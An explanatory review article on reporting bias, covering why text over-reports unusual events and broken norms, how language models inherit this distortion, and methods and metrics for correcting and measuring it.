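# Correcting reporting bias when machines learn facts and social norms

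## Why text misstates what usually happens

Reporting bias is the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens or is true. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gave the term this sense while discussing programs that collect general knowledge by reading. Most of these programs assumed that the more often a claim appears in text, the more likely it is to be true. Gordon and Van Durme checked this assumption against facts whose real frequency nobody disputes.

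In Google's Web 1T collection, a table of word sequences from roughly a trillion words of web text from about 2006, "murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, so murder is mentioned nearly four times as often. Mentions of somebody's eye or eyes number 18,455,030 and mentions of somebody's spleen 47,216, although nearly everyone has both. People in these texts are also late much more often than they are on time. A program that treated the counts as real-world frequencies would conclude that murder is more common than breathing and that few people have a spleen. A similar error occurred in Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its records of earlier people covered only famous ones.

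### Why the ordinary goes unwritten

The usual explanation starts with the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which treated talk as a cooperative activity and described the rules that cooperative speakers follow. His maxim of quantity has two parts: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. If I am mending a car and need four screws, Grice wrote, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six. The second part explains why writers seldom mention breathing, since a reader who already knows that people breathe gains nothing from being told. Grice doubted that this part was needed, because saying too much might only waste time, and a separate maxim, "be relevant", might already cover the case. For reporting bias it hardly matters which maxim applies, because under either one writers leave out what readers can supply for themselves.

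Writers also want to be interesting, which does not always lead them to report the rarer event. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a scratch on the left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, yet hardly anyone reports the scratch. A story about a forest fire mentions the burnt homes but not the dead chipmunks. Even when the more common thing is mentioned more often, reporting bias can distort the proportions. "Brown hair" outnumbers "red hair" in the web counts, 594,997 to 382,989, but red hair's share of these mentions is far larger than its share of the population.

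News coverage strongly favors interesting events over common ones. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared the share of deaths from each of 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with the share of articles that mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of those deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide's share of coverage in the New York Times was 43 times its share of deaths. One proposed explanation is that news depends on novelty, and heart disease offers little because it kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day.

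What a text over-reports depends partly on its genre. Sports pages over-report matches, and encyclopedias over-report people notable enough to have an entry. Our World in Data found that the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News cover deaths in much the same way despite their different politics, which suggests that genre affects coverage more than an outlet's politics does. Models may pick up these differences between genres. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that BERT, an early language model whose training text included Wikipedia, overestimated how often people die, perhaps because so many Wikipedia articles describe dead people. RoBERTa, trained on web text, overestimated newsworthy events such as murder and arrest. A correction fitted to one kind of text may well fail on another.

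Some knowledge almost never appears in any genre of text, for example that solid objects keep their shape or that you cannot grab what is out of reach. People learn such things before they can talk, or are born knowing them, and have no reason to write them down.

### Frequency times mention probability

All of these causes act on one quantity, the mention probability: the chance that somebody writes an event or fact down, given that it occurred or is true. The relation between text and world is then

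mentions ∝ true frequency × mention probability

and for two events A and B the unknown constant, which depends on the size of the collection, cancels out:

mentions(A) / mentions(B) = [frequency(A) / frequency(B)] × [mention probability(A) / mention probability(B)]

Eyes and spleens are the simplest case. Their base rates, meaning how often each occurs in the population of interest, are almost equal. Text mentions eyes about 390 times as often as spleens, and almost all of that gap comes from how likely writers are to mention each one.

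For murder and breathing, Shwartz and Choi took real-world rates from published American statistics. At 23,040 breaths a day, a person takes about 660 million in an average lifetime. One death in 229 is a murder, or about 0.0044 murders per lifetime. So breaths outnumber murders by about 150 billion to one, yet the web text mentions murder 3.9 times as often as breathing. A single murder is therefore about 590 billion times as likely to be mentioned as a single breath.

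That number depends heavily on the unit. If we count people who breathe instead of single breaths, the base rates are 229 to one, and the ratio of mention probabilities falls to about 900. Either unit is valid, but combining a base rate in one unit with a mention probability in the other gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of 660 million, and the mistake can't be detected from the text.

The relation simplifies in two places. A notorious murder may produce thousands of mentions, so with raw counts the "probability" is really an average number of mentions per occurrence. And people write about things that never happened. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, used a fuller version for the labels that people attach to photographs:

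P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

Their example compares a photograph of bananas, which people do not describe as yellow, with one of a yellow scooter, which they do. Yellow is present in both photographs, so only the first factor, P(mentioned | present), differs. The short relation drops the last term, which covers mentions of absent things. This omission causes little error for breathing but more for murder, because murder is common in fiction.

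### Why norms suffer most

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates two things that social psychologists call norms. A descriptive norm is what most people in a situation do, and an injunctive norm is what people there approve or disapprove of. Hardly anyone approves of littering, so the injunctive norm is much the same everywhere, but the descriptive norm changes from place to place. Cialdini and colleagues left handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital parking garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with them. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor beforehand or covered it with litter. On the clean floor, 11% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 41% on the littered floor.

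Someone learning about that garage from what people write would not read about drivers taking handbills into their cars, because everybody expects that. They might read a complaint about a driver who threw one on the ground. People are more likely to report a broken norm, because following one has nearly every feature that makes an event less likely to be mentioned. It is expected, dull and seldom has consequences worth telling.

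Suppose, for illustration, that people are fifty times as likely to write about a dropped handbill as about a kept one. The relation then implies that littering would make up 86% of the written cases from the clean garage and 97% of those from the littered one. The true figures are 11% and 41%, so the text would exaggerate littering in both places and hide most of the difference between them. The complaints still convey the injunctive norm quite accurately. A system trained on such text could therefore learn that people disapprove of littering but have a poor idea of how many people litter.

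Stating the ordinary outright does not simply undo this, because it can suggest that something else was expected. In Grice's first example, a man is asked how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and he replies that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The remark may be true, but it suggests that prison was a real possibility. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect with several hundred American participants. If a speaker reports that Anahita thanked her boss and adds, with emphasis, that she meant it, listeners may infer that she usually does not. Emphasis makes such inferences more likely, as does the chance to learn something unflattering about the person. So written statements that somebody kept a norm are scarce, and the few that exist may count as evidence that keeping it was in doubt.

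### How the distortion enters a language model

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in its training text. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token the writer used slightly more probable. Over billions of repetitions, the model comes to match the patterns in the text. Those patterns reflect how often something happens multiplied by how likely writers are to mention it, and training does not reward the model for telling the two apart.

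Developers train models in stages. Pretraining comes first and is the largest stage, using a varied collection of text. Fine-tuning comes at the end and uses far less data, often examples of good answers to users' requests. Post-training consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Midtraining is a recent addition between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of it as a phase that is usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, and that mixes more specialised data with general text. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, add that developers use it to raise data quality late in training. Reporting bias enters mainly in pretraining, which uses most of the ordinary human writing, but developers can try to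 correct it at any stage.

Models generalise across contexts, so they do not always repeat the counts in their training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that very large text-only models overcame some kinds of reporting bias when asked for the typical colours of objects. Events seem harder, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests a reason. Impossible events are nearly absent from text, so models rate them as improbable, but unlikely events are over-represented and look like likely ones. More recently, Chi and colleagues asked people and ten models how likely various everyday events were, querying the models in several ways. They scored agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Out of 28 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5.4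 with its reasoning mode on passed 0.4 for both typical and atypical events, at 0.43 and 0.51. Newer models may do better, but Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), who studied models that combine images and text, argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that size alone will not remove the bias, because the human habits behind it stay the same however much text one collects.

### Three ways to correct

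Some uses of text need no correction. Gordon and Van Durme note that a parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences, depends on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow. But for questions about the world, the reader wants to know how often something happens, and text gives only the product of that frequency and the rate at which people report it. More text of the same kind only measures the product more precisely.

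One can correct for reporting bias by dividing the number of times text mentions something by the estimated probability that writers mention it when it happens. The result is proportional to how often it happens. Estimating that probability requires a mention model, an explicit account of which true facts writers state and which they omit. An easier variant looks for phrases that mention ordinary facts in passing. Division works badly when mentions are very few, because a count of two divided by a tiny and uncertain probability is mostly noise, and a count of zero stays zero.

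Another option is to take the frequency from another source instead of from text. A survey or an official statistic can serve as a reference distribution, an outside measure of real frequencies. Adjusting a model's estimates to match it is called calibration. Images and video can also supply the missing facts (grounding), and so can people when asked directly for facts they would never volunteer (elicitation). All of these sources have omissions of their own, and the unit has to match, as the breathing example shows.

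The remaining option is to change the training data so that its frequencies match what usually happens. A developer can reweight the text, by counting some records more than others, or add a synthetic corpus, which is text written by a language model to include the routine conduct that people leave out. This acts directly on what the model learns, but the developer has to know how much routine conduct to add, and can get that number only from one of the other two methods or by guessing. The added text might also mislead the model, as with Grice's banker. If a thousand added stories mention that somebody did not steal, the model might learn that honesty is worth remarking on.

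Gordon and Van Durme sketched several of these ideas in 2013 but did not measure how much of the gap any of them would close. They proposed looking for sentences that reveal an expectation ("I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break), paying online workers to rate how often the extracted claims hold, and sampling video for mundane acts such as blinking.

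## Choosing what to correct and measuring the error

A correction needs a target, the quantity that the corrected figure should match. The target could be how often something happens, how often people believe it happens, how plausible it is, or how often people write about it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show that the right answer depends on the target. A model that imitates text should write "heads" as often as human writers do. A model that guesses the next toss should always answer "heads", because heads is more likely. A model that describes the coin should answer "60%".

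### Picking the target

Frequency in the world is the right target for questions about risk, or about how many people follow a norm. One must first choose the unit, as in the breathing example. Gordon and Van Durme give American figures for 2006, when cars crashed 4.3 million times, motorcycles 101,474 times and planes 83 times. Cars rank first by number of crashes, but motorcycles were about three times as likely as cars to crash per mile travelled. Web text matches neither ranking, since it mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

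People's beliefs are a better target than real frequencies for a system that predicts how readers will take a story or how respondents will answer a survey, but they are a poor substitute for those frequencies. *CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in language models, summarises Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people judge frequency partly by how easily examples come to mind, so they give vivid events too much weight. People also read the same news that models learn from, so a model that agrees with them may share their error.

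Plausibility is a looser notion and doesn't convert into a percentage. Murder, for example, is plausible but very rare. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people give impossible events, such as chilling a drink with fire, essentially the same near-zero likelihood as inconceivable ones, such as chilling it with yesterday, yet can easily tell the two kinds apart. Plausibility is enough for rejecting nonsense or choosing between two readings of a sentence, but not for estimating how many people return a lost wallet.

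Uncorrected text frequency is sometimes the right figure to use, as it is for a parser or a program that continues a story in a human style. Gordon and Van Durme add that it can help a system decide which conclusions are worth drawing. A system told that John is a person could infer that he has skin cells, but it would be more useful to infer that he probably has a job and lives somewhere. The bias toward interesting facts helps here because it shows what people care about. An assistant may therefore need text frequency to choose what to mention and world frequency to estimate how likely it is.

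### A worked example: punctuality

In the web counts that Gordon and Van Durme used, "was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. If these counts reflected how often each event happens, people would be punctual 6% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the true rate is 80%.

The most useful measure of the error is a ratio of odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

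true odds of being on time = 0.80 / 0.20 = 4

odds in the text = 23,997 / 368,922 = 0.065

error = 4 / 0.065 ≈ 61

With percentages, the size of the error seems to depend on which outcome one looks at, since the text understates punctuality by a factor of 13 and overstates lateness by a factor of 4.7. The odds ratio is 61 either way. Under the relation between mentions and frequency given earlier, this means that if the 80% is right, a late arrival is 61 times as likely to be mentioned as a punctual one.

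The accuracy of this result depends on the assumed rate. If the true rate were 70%, the factor would be 36, and if it were 90%, the factor would be 138. The counts are also rough, because "was late" appears in sentences about trains and in phrases like "it was late." Further processing can add to the error. Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, extracted the claim that a person may be late 31,168 times and the claim that a person may be on time 14 times, so its odds are off by a factor of about 8,900.

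Where no survey exists, logic can sometimes put a lower bound on the error. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, so the true odds of winning are at most 1. In the web counts, "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, so the text overstates the odds by a factor of at least 6.

### Measuring many events at once

For a whole list of events there are two common summaries. A rank correlation sorts the events by real frequency and by estimated frequency and checks whether the orders agree, on a scale from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It ignores size, so a model that put breathing just ahead of murder would lose nothing for making them nearly equal. A divergence compares the sizes as well. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where P is the real distribution and Q the estimate:

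D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero for a perfect match and 1.75 for the punctuality example.

Shwartz and Choi used this divergence to test whether language models correct the bias in their training text. They gathered real lifetime frequencies for about twenty actions and events, from thinking to being murdered. They then gave three models openings such as "The person is" and recorded each verb's score as the next word. For comparison, they took counts of the same verbs from web text. The table shows their divergences, the rank correlations calculated from the 20 actions in their appendix, and each source's share of the total for being murdered, which in reality is less than two parts in a trillion.

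| Source | Divergence from reality | Rank correlation with reality | Share given to being murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web counts | 2.94 | 0.08 | 3.0% |
| BERT | 3.77 | 0.22 | 5.2% |
| RoBERTa | 3.08 | −0.41 | 7.9% |
| GPT-2 | 3.77 | 0.17 | 0.1% |

Shwartz and Choi concluded that models make unspoken events more plausible but overrate very rare ones, and so end up further from reality than the raw counts. BERT, for instance, gave breathing 2% of the total, compared with 0.35% in the web counts and 24% in reality. It also rated murder above the web counts, but GPT-2 rated it well below them. BERT's reported divergence of 3.77 does not fit the appendix, where BERT comes closer than the web counts on thinking, breathing and blinking, which together make up 89% of the real total. The appendix scores imply a divergence below 2. The claim that models did worse than raw counts is therefore safer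 for RoBERTa and GPT-2 than for BERT.

Which model is best also depends on the measure. RoBERTa has the lowest divergence of the three models but by far the worst ranking. The divergence weights each event by its real frequency, so the estimate for murder barely affects it except by reducing the share left for common acts. The divergence also becomes infinite if the estimate for a real event is zero, as it was for blinking in two of the models, unless one drops or smooths that term. Researchers who care about rare events should report the odds ratios for those events separately.

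In a second experiment, models chose the more likely cause or effect of an event from two options. The best model was right 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always picking the more common answer. When the models wrote their own continuations, they produced both ordinary and sensational outcomes. For example, after a man turned on a faucet, one version of GPT-2 described water flowing into the bathtub in one continuation and blood spraying everywhere in another.

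### Checking the reference

The reference distribution can also be wrong. Shwartz and Choi's lifetime figure for arrests, 0.0315 per person, is actually the rate for a single year, 3,152.6 arrests per 100,000 people. This makes it too low by a factor of nearly 80 over an average life, and their figure for injuries seems to have the same error. Correcting both figures still leaves RoBERTa with the worst ranking, but the error would have ruined the result of a study of arrests.

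*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of work that uses models in place of respondents, recommends reporting the population, weighting and precision of any human benchmark. It also warns that a model can match the human average while making errors that cancel out. Suppose people are on time for 95% of job interviews and 65% of parties, and the two occasions are equally common. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the average right.

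Precision matters most for rare events. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) built reference probabilities from an American health survey and required at least 100 respondents for every combination of characteristics. That minimum is reasonable for diabetes, but if an event happens to one person in a thousand, a group of 100 will contain no cases about nine times out of ten, and the reference probability will wrongly be zero.

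### Impossible and merely unlikely events

When real frequencies are scarce, a test can ask only which of two events is more plausible. *Event knowledge in large language models* did this with 1,215 pairs of sentences and five models released between 2018 and 2023. Many of the pairs swapped the participants to make a sensible sentence implausible. The result could be impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", or only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". A model passed if it gave the sensible version a higher probability.

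On the main set of sentences, the models passed 96% of the pairs with an impossible event and 78% of those with an unlikely one. People scored 100% and 95%. Larger models did better on unlikely events, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 84%. The probabilities also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers replaced words with near-synonyms, people's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at 0.27 to 0.56. A sentence's probability is therefore a poor measure of plausibility unless the sentences being compared have almost the same wording.

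Those tests compared odd events with typical ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared unlikely events with impossible ones, using words chosen to mislead. For example, an explorer could conceivably give a car a parking ticket but a brake could not, even though the word "brake" is associated with cars. On sentences like these, every model tested rated the impossible version as more likely at least half the time. Scale did not help, and no model in a family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters rose above chance at any point in training.

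*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replied that models contain more information about which events are likely or possible than their sentence probabilities show. A model represents each sentence internally as long lists of numbers. Lepori and colleagues took pairs of probable and improbable sentences, subtracted one representation from the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction that separates the two categories. They did the same for impossible and for inconceivable events. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, even when the wording was misleading. Part of the apparent failure therefore comes from using sentence probability as the measure. However, the result concerns categories, and a model that can tell unlikely events from impossible ones may still be unable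 to tell whether an unlikely event has a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance.

### Where current models stand

Most of these studies used base models, which have had no training as assistants, and measured the probabilities they assign to words. Wagner and Abend argue that this is the wrong way to learn what a model can tell us about the world, because training for good answers pushes those probabilities toward the single best response. They recommend asking the model to state a probability. The way the question is asked makes a large difference in practice, and it is safer to ask for a number than for a verbal estimate. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to words such as "unlikely", and that asking the models to explain their answers did not remove the gap.

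Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, compared how likely people and models judged various outcomes to be. They took 105 random items from COPA, the two-option test that Shwartz and Choi had used, and split each into two, one for each possible outcome. For each of the resulting 210 items, such as "A drought occurred in the region; the crops perished", 25 to 30 people rated the likelihood of the outcome from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, answered each item 30 times. The models agreed with people about conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely. They matched people poorly on those in between, because they rarely gave middling answers, and their answers almost never varied as much as people's did. A new group of people gave almost the same ratings as the first, with a correlation of 0.98, so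 the middling ratings were not just noise. The target here is people's beliefs, since the study did not measure how often the outcomes actually occur.

The results are worse for real frequencies. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) drew questions from ten American datasets about subjects such as health, work, spending and crime. One question was how likely a 16-year-old is to have ever used marijuana. They measured error as the sum of absolute differences between the model's distribution and the real one, which avoids the Kullback–Leibler divergence's problems with rare events. A score of 100 meant that the model was statistically indistinguishable from the data, and zero meant that it did no better than an answer requiring no knowledge, such as 50% for everything or, on the harder yes-or-no questions, "never" for anything that happens to less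 than half of people.

When asked directly for a probability, the best open models scored 41 on questions with one personal characteristic and 33 on questions with several. When the researchers asked the question itself and read off the probability the model assigned to each answer, the best scores were 22 and 17. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini beat the open models on a subset of the harder questions, but both scored below the 46 points for always giving the population average. Web search did not fix GPT-4.1's failures on the eleven tasks where it had scored zero.

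These two models date from early 2025, and newer ones may have improved, but a similar comparison from September 2026 is not encouraging. *Population Fidelity* (2026) tested how well models reproduce the survey answers of different demographic groups, compared with a baseline that gives every group the same average answer. Models were more accurate than this baseline in only 7 of 164 combinations, although in 134 they captured some of the differences between groups. Both baselines are demanding, because they take the average from the survey itself while the model has to estimate it. Still, a correction for reporting bias should supply that average. Current models can mostly tell ordinary things from absurd ones, but their percentages are not yet good enough to use without a reference.

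### Three checks on a correction

A correction should be tested on new items, not just reworded versions of those used to build it. If punctuality at work helped to fit the correction, the test should include other conduct, such as returning library books. Lepori and colleagues built their directions from one dataset and tested them on three others, which contained different kinds of impossibility. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark of numerical estimates, uses random combinations of conditions and computes a new statistic for each, so that a model can't just recall a published figure. Researchers studying alignment pretraining, which adds text about well-behaved AI systems, withhold a set of questions for the same purpose. The test data should also come from outside ordinary text, which can have its own reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi's colour test, for example, had this problem because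 it scored models against Wikipedia sentences.

A correction that adds training data needs a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Without one, nobody can tell whether a change in performance came from the new content or from the extra training. Extra training can even make a model worse. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models rely on text frequency when judging whether one statement follows from another, and that fine-tuning them on such judgments increased that reliance.

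The remaining danger is overcorrection, which makes rare events seem rarer than they are. Suppose a correction raises the estimate of punctuality from 6% to 99%, when the truth is 80%. The error has shrunk from 74 percentage points to 19, but the odds are now wrong by a factor of 25 in the other direction, and a system that plans with them will hardly ever allow for a late arrival. Averaging the error over many events can hide this, because answering "never" adds very little error when something happens 1% of the time. The test should therefore group events by their real frequency and report the odds ratio for each group, with enough data in the rarest group to distinguish "seldom" from "never". It should include both rare events that people often write about, like murder, and rare events that they rarely mention, like a scratch on the left bicep, because a correction that lowers the estimate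 for everything unusual will improve it for murder and worsen it for the scratch.

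## Finding ordinary facts that text implies

Writers leave out what readers already know, but their sentences still depend on that knowledge. Gordon and Van Durme listed several constructions that imply ordinary facts. In a presupposition, the speaker takes something for granted and expects the listener to accept it. In a disappointed expectation, the speaker reports that the usual thing did not happen. In an implicit denial, the speaker describes an exception, which suggests that the usual case is different. The table gives one of their examples of each, followed by a similar sentence about a norm.

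| Construction | Sentence | What it implies | Sentence about a norm | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | Both my legs hurt. | People normally have two legs. | She forgot to return the library book. | Borrowers should return books. |
| Disappointed expectation | I dropped the glass, but it didn't break. | Dropped glasses often break. | He left without paying. | Customers normally pay before leaving. |
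| Implicit denial | The tree had no branches. | Trees usually have branches. | An uninvited guest came to the wedding. | Wedding guests usually have an invitation. |

Disappointed expectations are especially useful for learning norms, because the bias toward reporting exceptions becomes evidence of what is normal. A program that treats reports of customers leaving without paying as exceptions will infer that customers usually pay, whereas only counting the reports would lead it to infer that theft is common.

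The inference is still weak. The sentence would read the same whether 80% or 99.9% of customers pay. It also does not show whether the writer expected payment because people usually pay or because they ought to. Implicit denials can even mislead. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" shows only that pencils are not always blue. Similarly, "an honest mechanic fixed my car" implies that some mechanics are dishonest. A program that concluded that most mechanics are dishonest would be treating one writer's suspicion as fact.

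Writers also mention ordinary acts to identify someone, as in "the man I met yesterday" or "the woman who paid before me". These acts do not need to be interesting to be mentioned, so how often they appear in text should be closer to how often they happen. Even in such phrases, Gordon and Van Durme found many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

### Turning exceptions into rules

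*Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences* (Gordon and Schubert, 2011) describes a program that converts such sentences into if–then rules. The program searches parsed sentences with eight hand-written patterns built around cue words such as "but", "yet" and "hoping to". It removes incidental details, makes the first half of the sentence the condition, and reverses the meaning of the second half to form the conclusion. From a sentence about a ship that "ran out her big guns, but did not fire a shot", it derives the rule that if a ship runs out its guns, it may fire.

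Reversing the second half is a mistake when "but" merely contrasts something good with something bad. "He is very clever but eccentric" does not imply that clever people are usually conventional. The program therefore looks up both adjectives in a list of positive and negative words, and if one is positive and the other negative, it does not reverse the second half. It has no such check for whole clauses.

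Two judges rated 100 rules drawn from personal stories on blogs, on a scale from 1 (a reasonable general claim) to 5 (not a reasonable general claim). Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.55. One good rule was the small social norm that someone who texts a man may get a reply. One bad rule was that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid pointless conversations, which may have been true only of the girl in the story. Rules that are true of only one case can normally be spotted because they don't recur, but Gordon and Schubert point out that the same pair of clauses is unlikely to appear several times, so most rules of this kind rest on a single sentence.

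### Estimating frequency from complaints

Expectations about time come up in text often enough to be counted. In 2012, Gordon and Schubert's *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* described a five-step procedure that started from sentences like "Bob hasn't slept in two days". This is worth saying only if people normally sleep more often than that, and hardly anyone would remark that Bob hasn't slept in two hours.

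1. Collect candidate events. They used the claims that Knext had extracted most often, such as that a person may eat bread, and kept those in which somebody does something.
2. Remove lasting states. People do things "suddenly", "accidentally" or "repeatedly", but nobody suddenly has a head. A claim stayed in if web counts showed it with adverbs from at least two of four such groups.
3. Keep regular events. The program searched news, books, blogs and Wikipedia for each event together with phrases such as "regularly", "like clockwork" or "every week". Brushing one's teeth is regular in this sense, while overcoming adversity is not.
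4. Sort the evidence into five buckets: hourly, daily, weekly, monthly and yearly. Some phrases give the frequency outright ("his daily bread"). Complaints about a gap imply that people expect the event at least that often. Mentions of the last or next occasion ("I took a shower last year") imply that it happens at most that often.
5. Choose a bucket for each of these kinds of evidence, then combine the choices.

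The last step has to allow for exaggeration, such as people claiming they haven't slept in weeks. For complaints, the program starts at the hourly bucket and moves to the next bucket only if it has at least two-thirds as many matches as the current one. Suppose it finds 3 complaints about sleep in the hourly bucket, 40 in the daily and 12 in the weekly. It moves from hourly to daily and stays there, because the weekly bucket would need at least 27. It treats explicit frequencies the same way, but for last and next occasions it works backwards from yearly.

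The program then compares the two buckets with the most matches. If at least two other buckets lie between them, it picks the one with more matches. Otherwise, it picks the one with fewer. For example, if people say they haven't slept for days and for years, the answer is days. If they say they haven't showered for hours or for days, the answer is also days, as a cautious lower limit.

Two judges rated 200 of the results, for example that men who regularly play video games do so daily or several times a week. On a scale from 1 (agree) through 3 (unsure) to 5 (disagree), their average ratings were 2.45 and 2.46. A baseline that labelled every event "daily" scored 3.06 and 3.51 on 100 claims. This comparison is biased in favour of the buckets because the baseline's claims had not passed the regularity test, and it is unknown how well "daily" would have done on the 200 regular events. The judges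 also thought that about 30 of 100 events that the test had rejected were regular. They had no measured frequencies, so they compared the results with their own expectations.

The results also describe only how often people do something if they do it at all. "He hasn't paid the rent in two months" suggests that tenants pay monthly, but it doesn't show how many people rent or what share of them pay on time, so those base rates have to come from another source. Later researchers used similar patterns to train models of how long events last and how often they happen.

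### Size and weight from verbs

People rarely write that a person is bigger than a ball, but they often write about people throwing balls. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *VERB PHYSICS*, noticed that "x threw y" usually implies that x is bigger, heavier and slower than y. They set out to infer what each verb implies and how pairs of objects compare, using each to help infer the other.

Their program finds objects that appear with a verb more often than chance would predict. If "person" and "basketball" often appear with "threw", it links the relative size of people and basketballs to the relative size that "threw" implies, and treats the two as likely to match. Once the program has the answer that people are bigger than basketballs, it gives a higher probability to throwers being bigger than what they throw, and so to people being bigger than other things they throw. It also links similar verbs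 to each other, and similar objects to each other. Online workers supplied some initial answers.

The program compared objects by size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed. On verb patterns it had not seen, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 66% for a classifier that used only word vectors (lists of numbers that represent how words are used) and 44% for always giving the most common answer. On new pairs of objects, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 66% for the classifier and 51% for the most common answer. Its accuracy for size was 74% on verb patterns and 75% on object pairs, and for weight it was 71% and 76%.

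These results depend on a fair amount of human help. To judge verbs, the program needed the workers' answers for 20% of the object pairs, and to judge object pairs, it needed their answers for 20% of the verbs. With only 5%, its accuracy fell to 65% on verbs and 66% on objects, no better than the classifier. The test also left out comparisons on which fewer than two of three workers agreed, or for which they saw no general relation, which removed between a quarter and a half of the 813 verb patterns. Verbs with several meanings caused some of the errors. For example, someone who catches a runner is faster than the runner, but someone who catches a baseball is slower than the ball.

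Verbs can imply norms as well. "Borrow" implies that the thing should be returned, and "gatecrash" implies that guests need an invitation. Forbes and Choi did not test such cases, and their method would show whether a norm favors or opposes an action, but not how many people follow it.

### Books for small children

Another approach is to use texts whose writers can't assume that readers know ordinary facts. Romero and Razniewski (2022), in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?*, tried this with 496 books for children aged one to six. To justify looking beyond the usual sources, they note that English Wikipedia describes fires as cold 238 times and as hot only 173 times.

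Researchers searched for 4,245 simple facts, such as that alligators are green. These facts appeared three times as often per sentence in the children's books as in general web text, and five times as often per word. They appeared hardly more often in books for readers of about 12 to 14 than in the web text, so the advantage seems limited to books for very young children.

Romero and Razniewski then trained BERT further on the books and tested it on filling in missing words. The share of correct first guesses rose from 9.1% to 10.6% on one set of simple facts and from 32.7% to 37.4% on another, but fell from 18.8% to 17.7% on a third, whose sentences were less natural. The extra training also brought in some fiction. When completing a sentence about what bears do, the original model predicted "Club" and "Town", while the retrained one predicted that they eat, walk and sleep, but also sing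 and dance.

The books contain only about 2 megabytes of text in total, so they can supplement a training corpus but not replace it. The study tested facts about objects and animals, and it is unclear how far the result extends to conduct. Children's stories may well state outright that people should share and say thank you, but a model would learn from this what adults approve of, not how often people do these things.

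### What these methods miss

All of these methods need somebody to write a sentence that depends on the fact, so they rarely recover the physical basics that people learn before they can talk. Some norms also leave no record because people enforce them without stating them, so a program has no written complaint to learn from. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that people often punish a breach with silence, avoidance or exclusion, without saying which rule somebody broke, and that online communities often remove a post without explanation.

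Statements that somebody kept a norm are hard to use, because readers disagree about what they imply. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, analysed 1,056 responses to short stories in which a character mentions something obvious, such as that Mary ate at a restaurant ("She ate there!"). In half of the responses, people inferred that the act was unusual for the person. In 43% they drew no such inference, and in the rest they considered it and rejected it. The share who drew the inference ranged from 15% to 71% between stories. Chi and colleagues found that a mention without emphasis more often made people think the act was typical of the person. A program that applied any fixed rule to "he paid before leaving" would therefore often be wrong.

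Repetition can produce false rules too. Gordon and Van Durme report that Knext learned from mentions of the film *True Lies* that lies may be true, and from a common idiom that pigs may fly. They suggest counting distinct sentences instead of total mentions, and giving more weight to facts that several different constructions support.

### Have language models replaced the patterns?

Language models can recognise an implication in almost any wording, which hand-written patterns can't. In *TComQA*, Nair, Sankar and Pal (2025) used one model to write questions about the timing of events in chat summaries and news, and another to answer them. From a statement that Emma will be home soon, for example, the system generated the question of when she will be home and the answer "6PM". Judges accepted 81% of 150 sampled answers, but only 72% of those about frequency. The sample had only about 30 answers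 of each type, so that gap could be partly chance.

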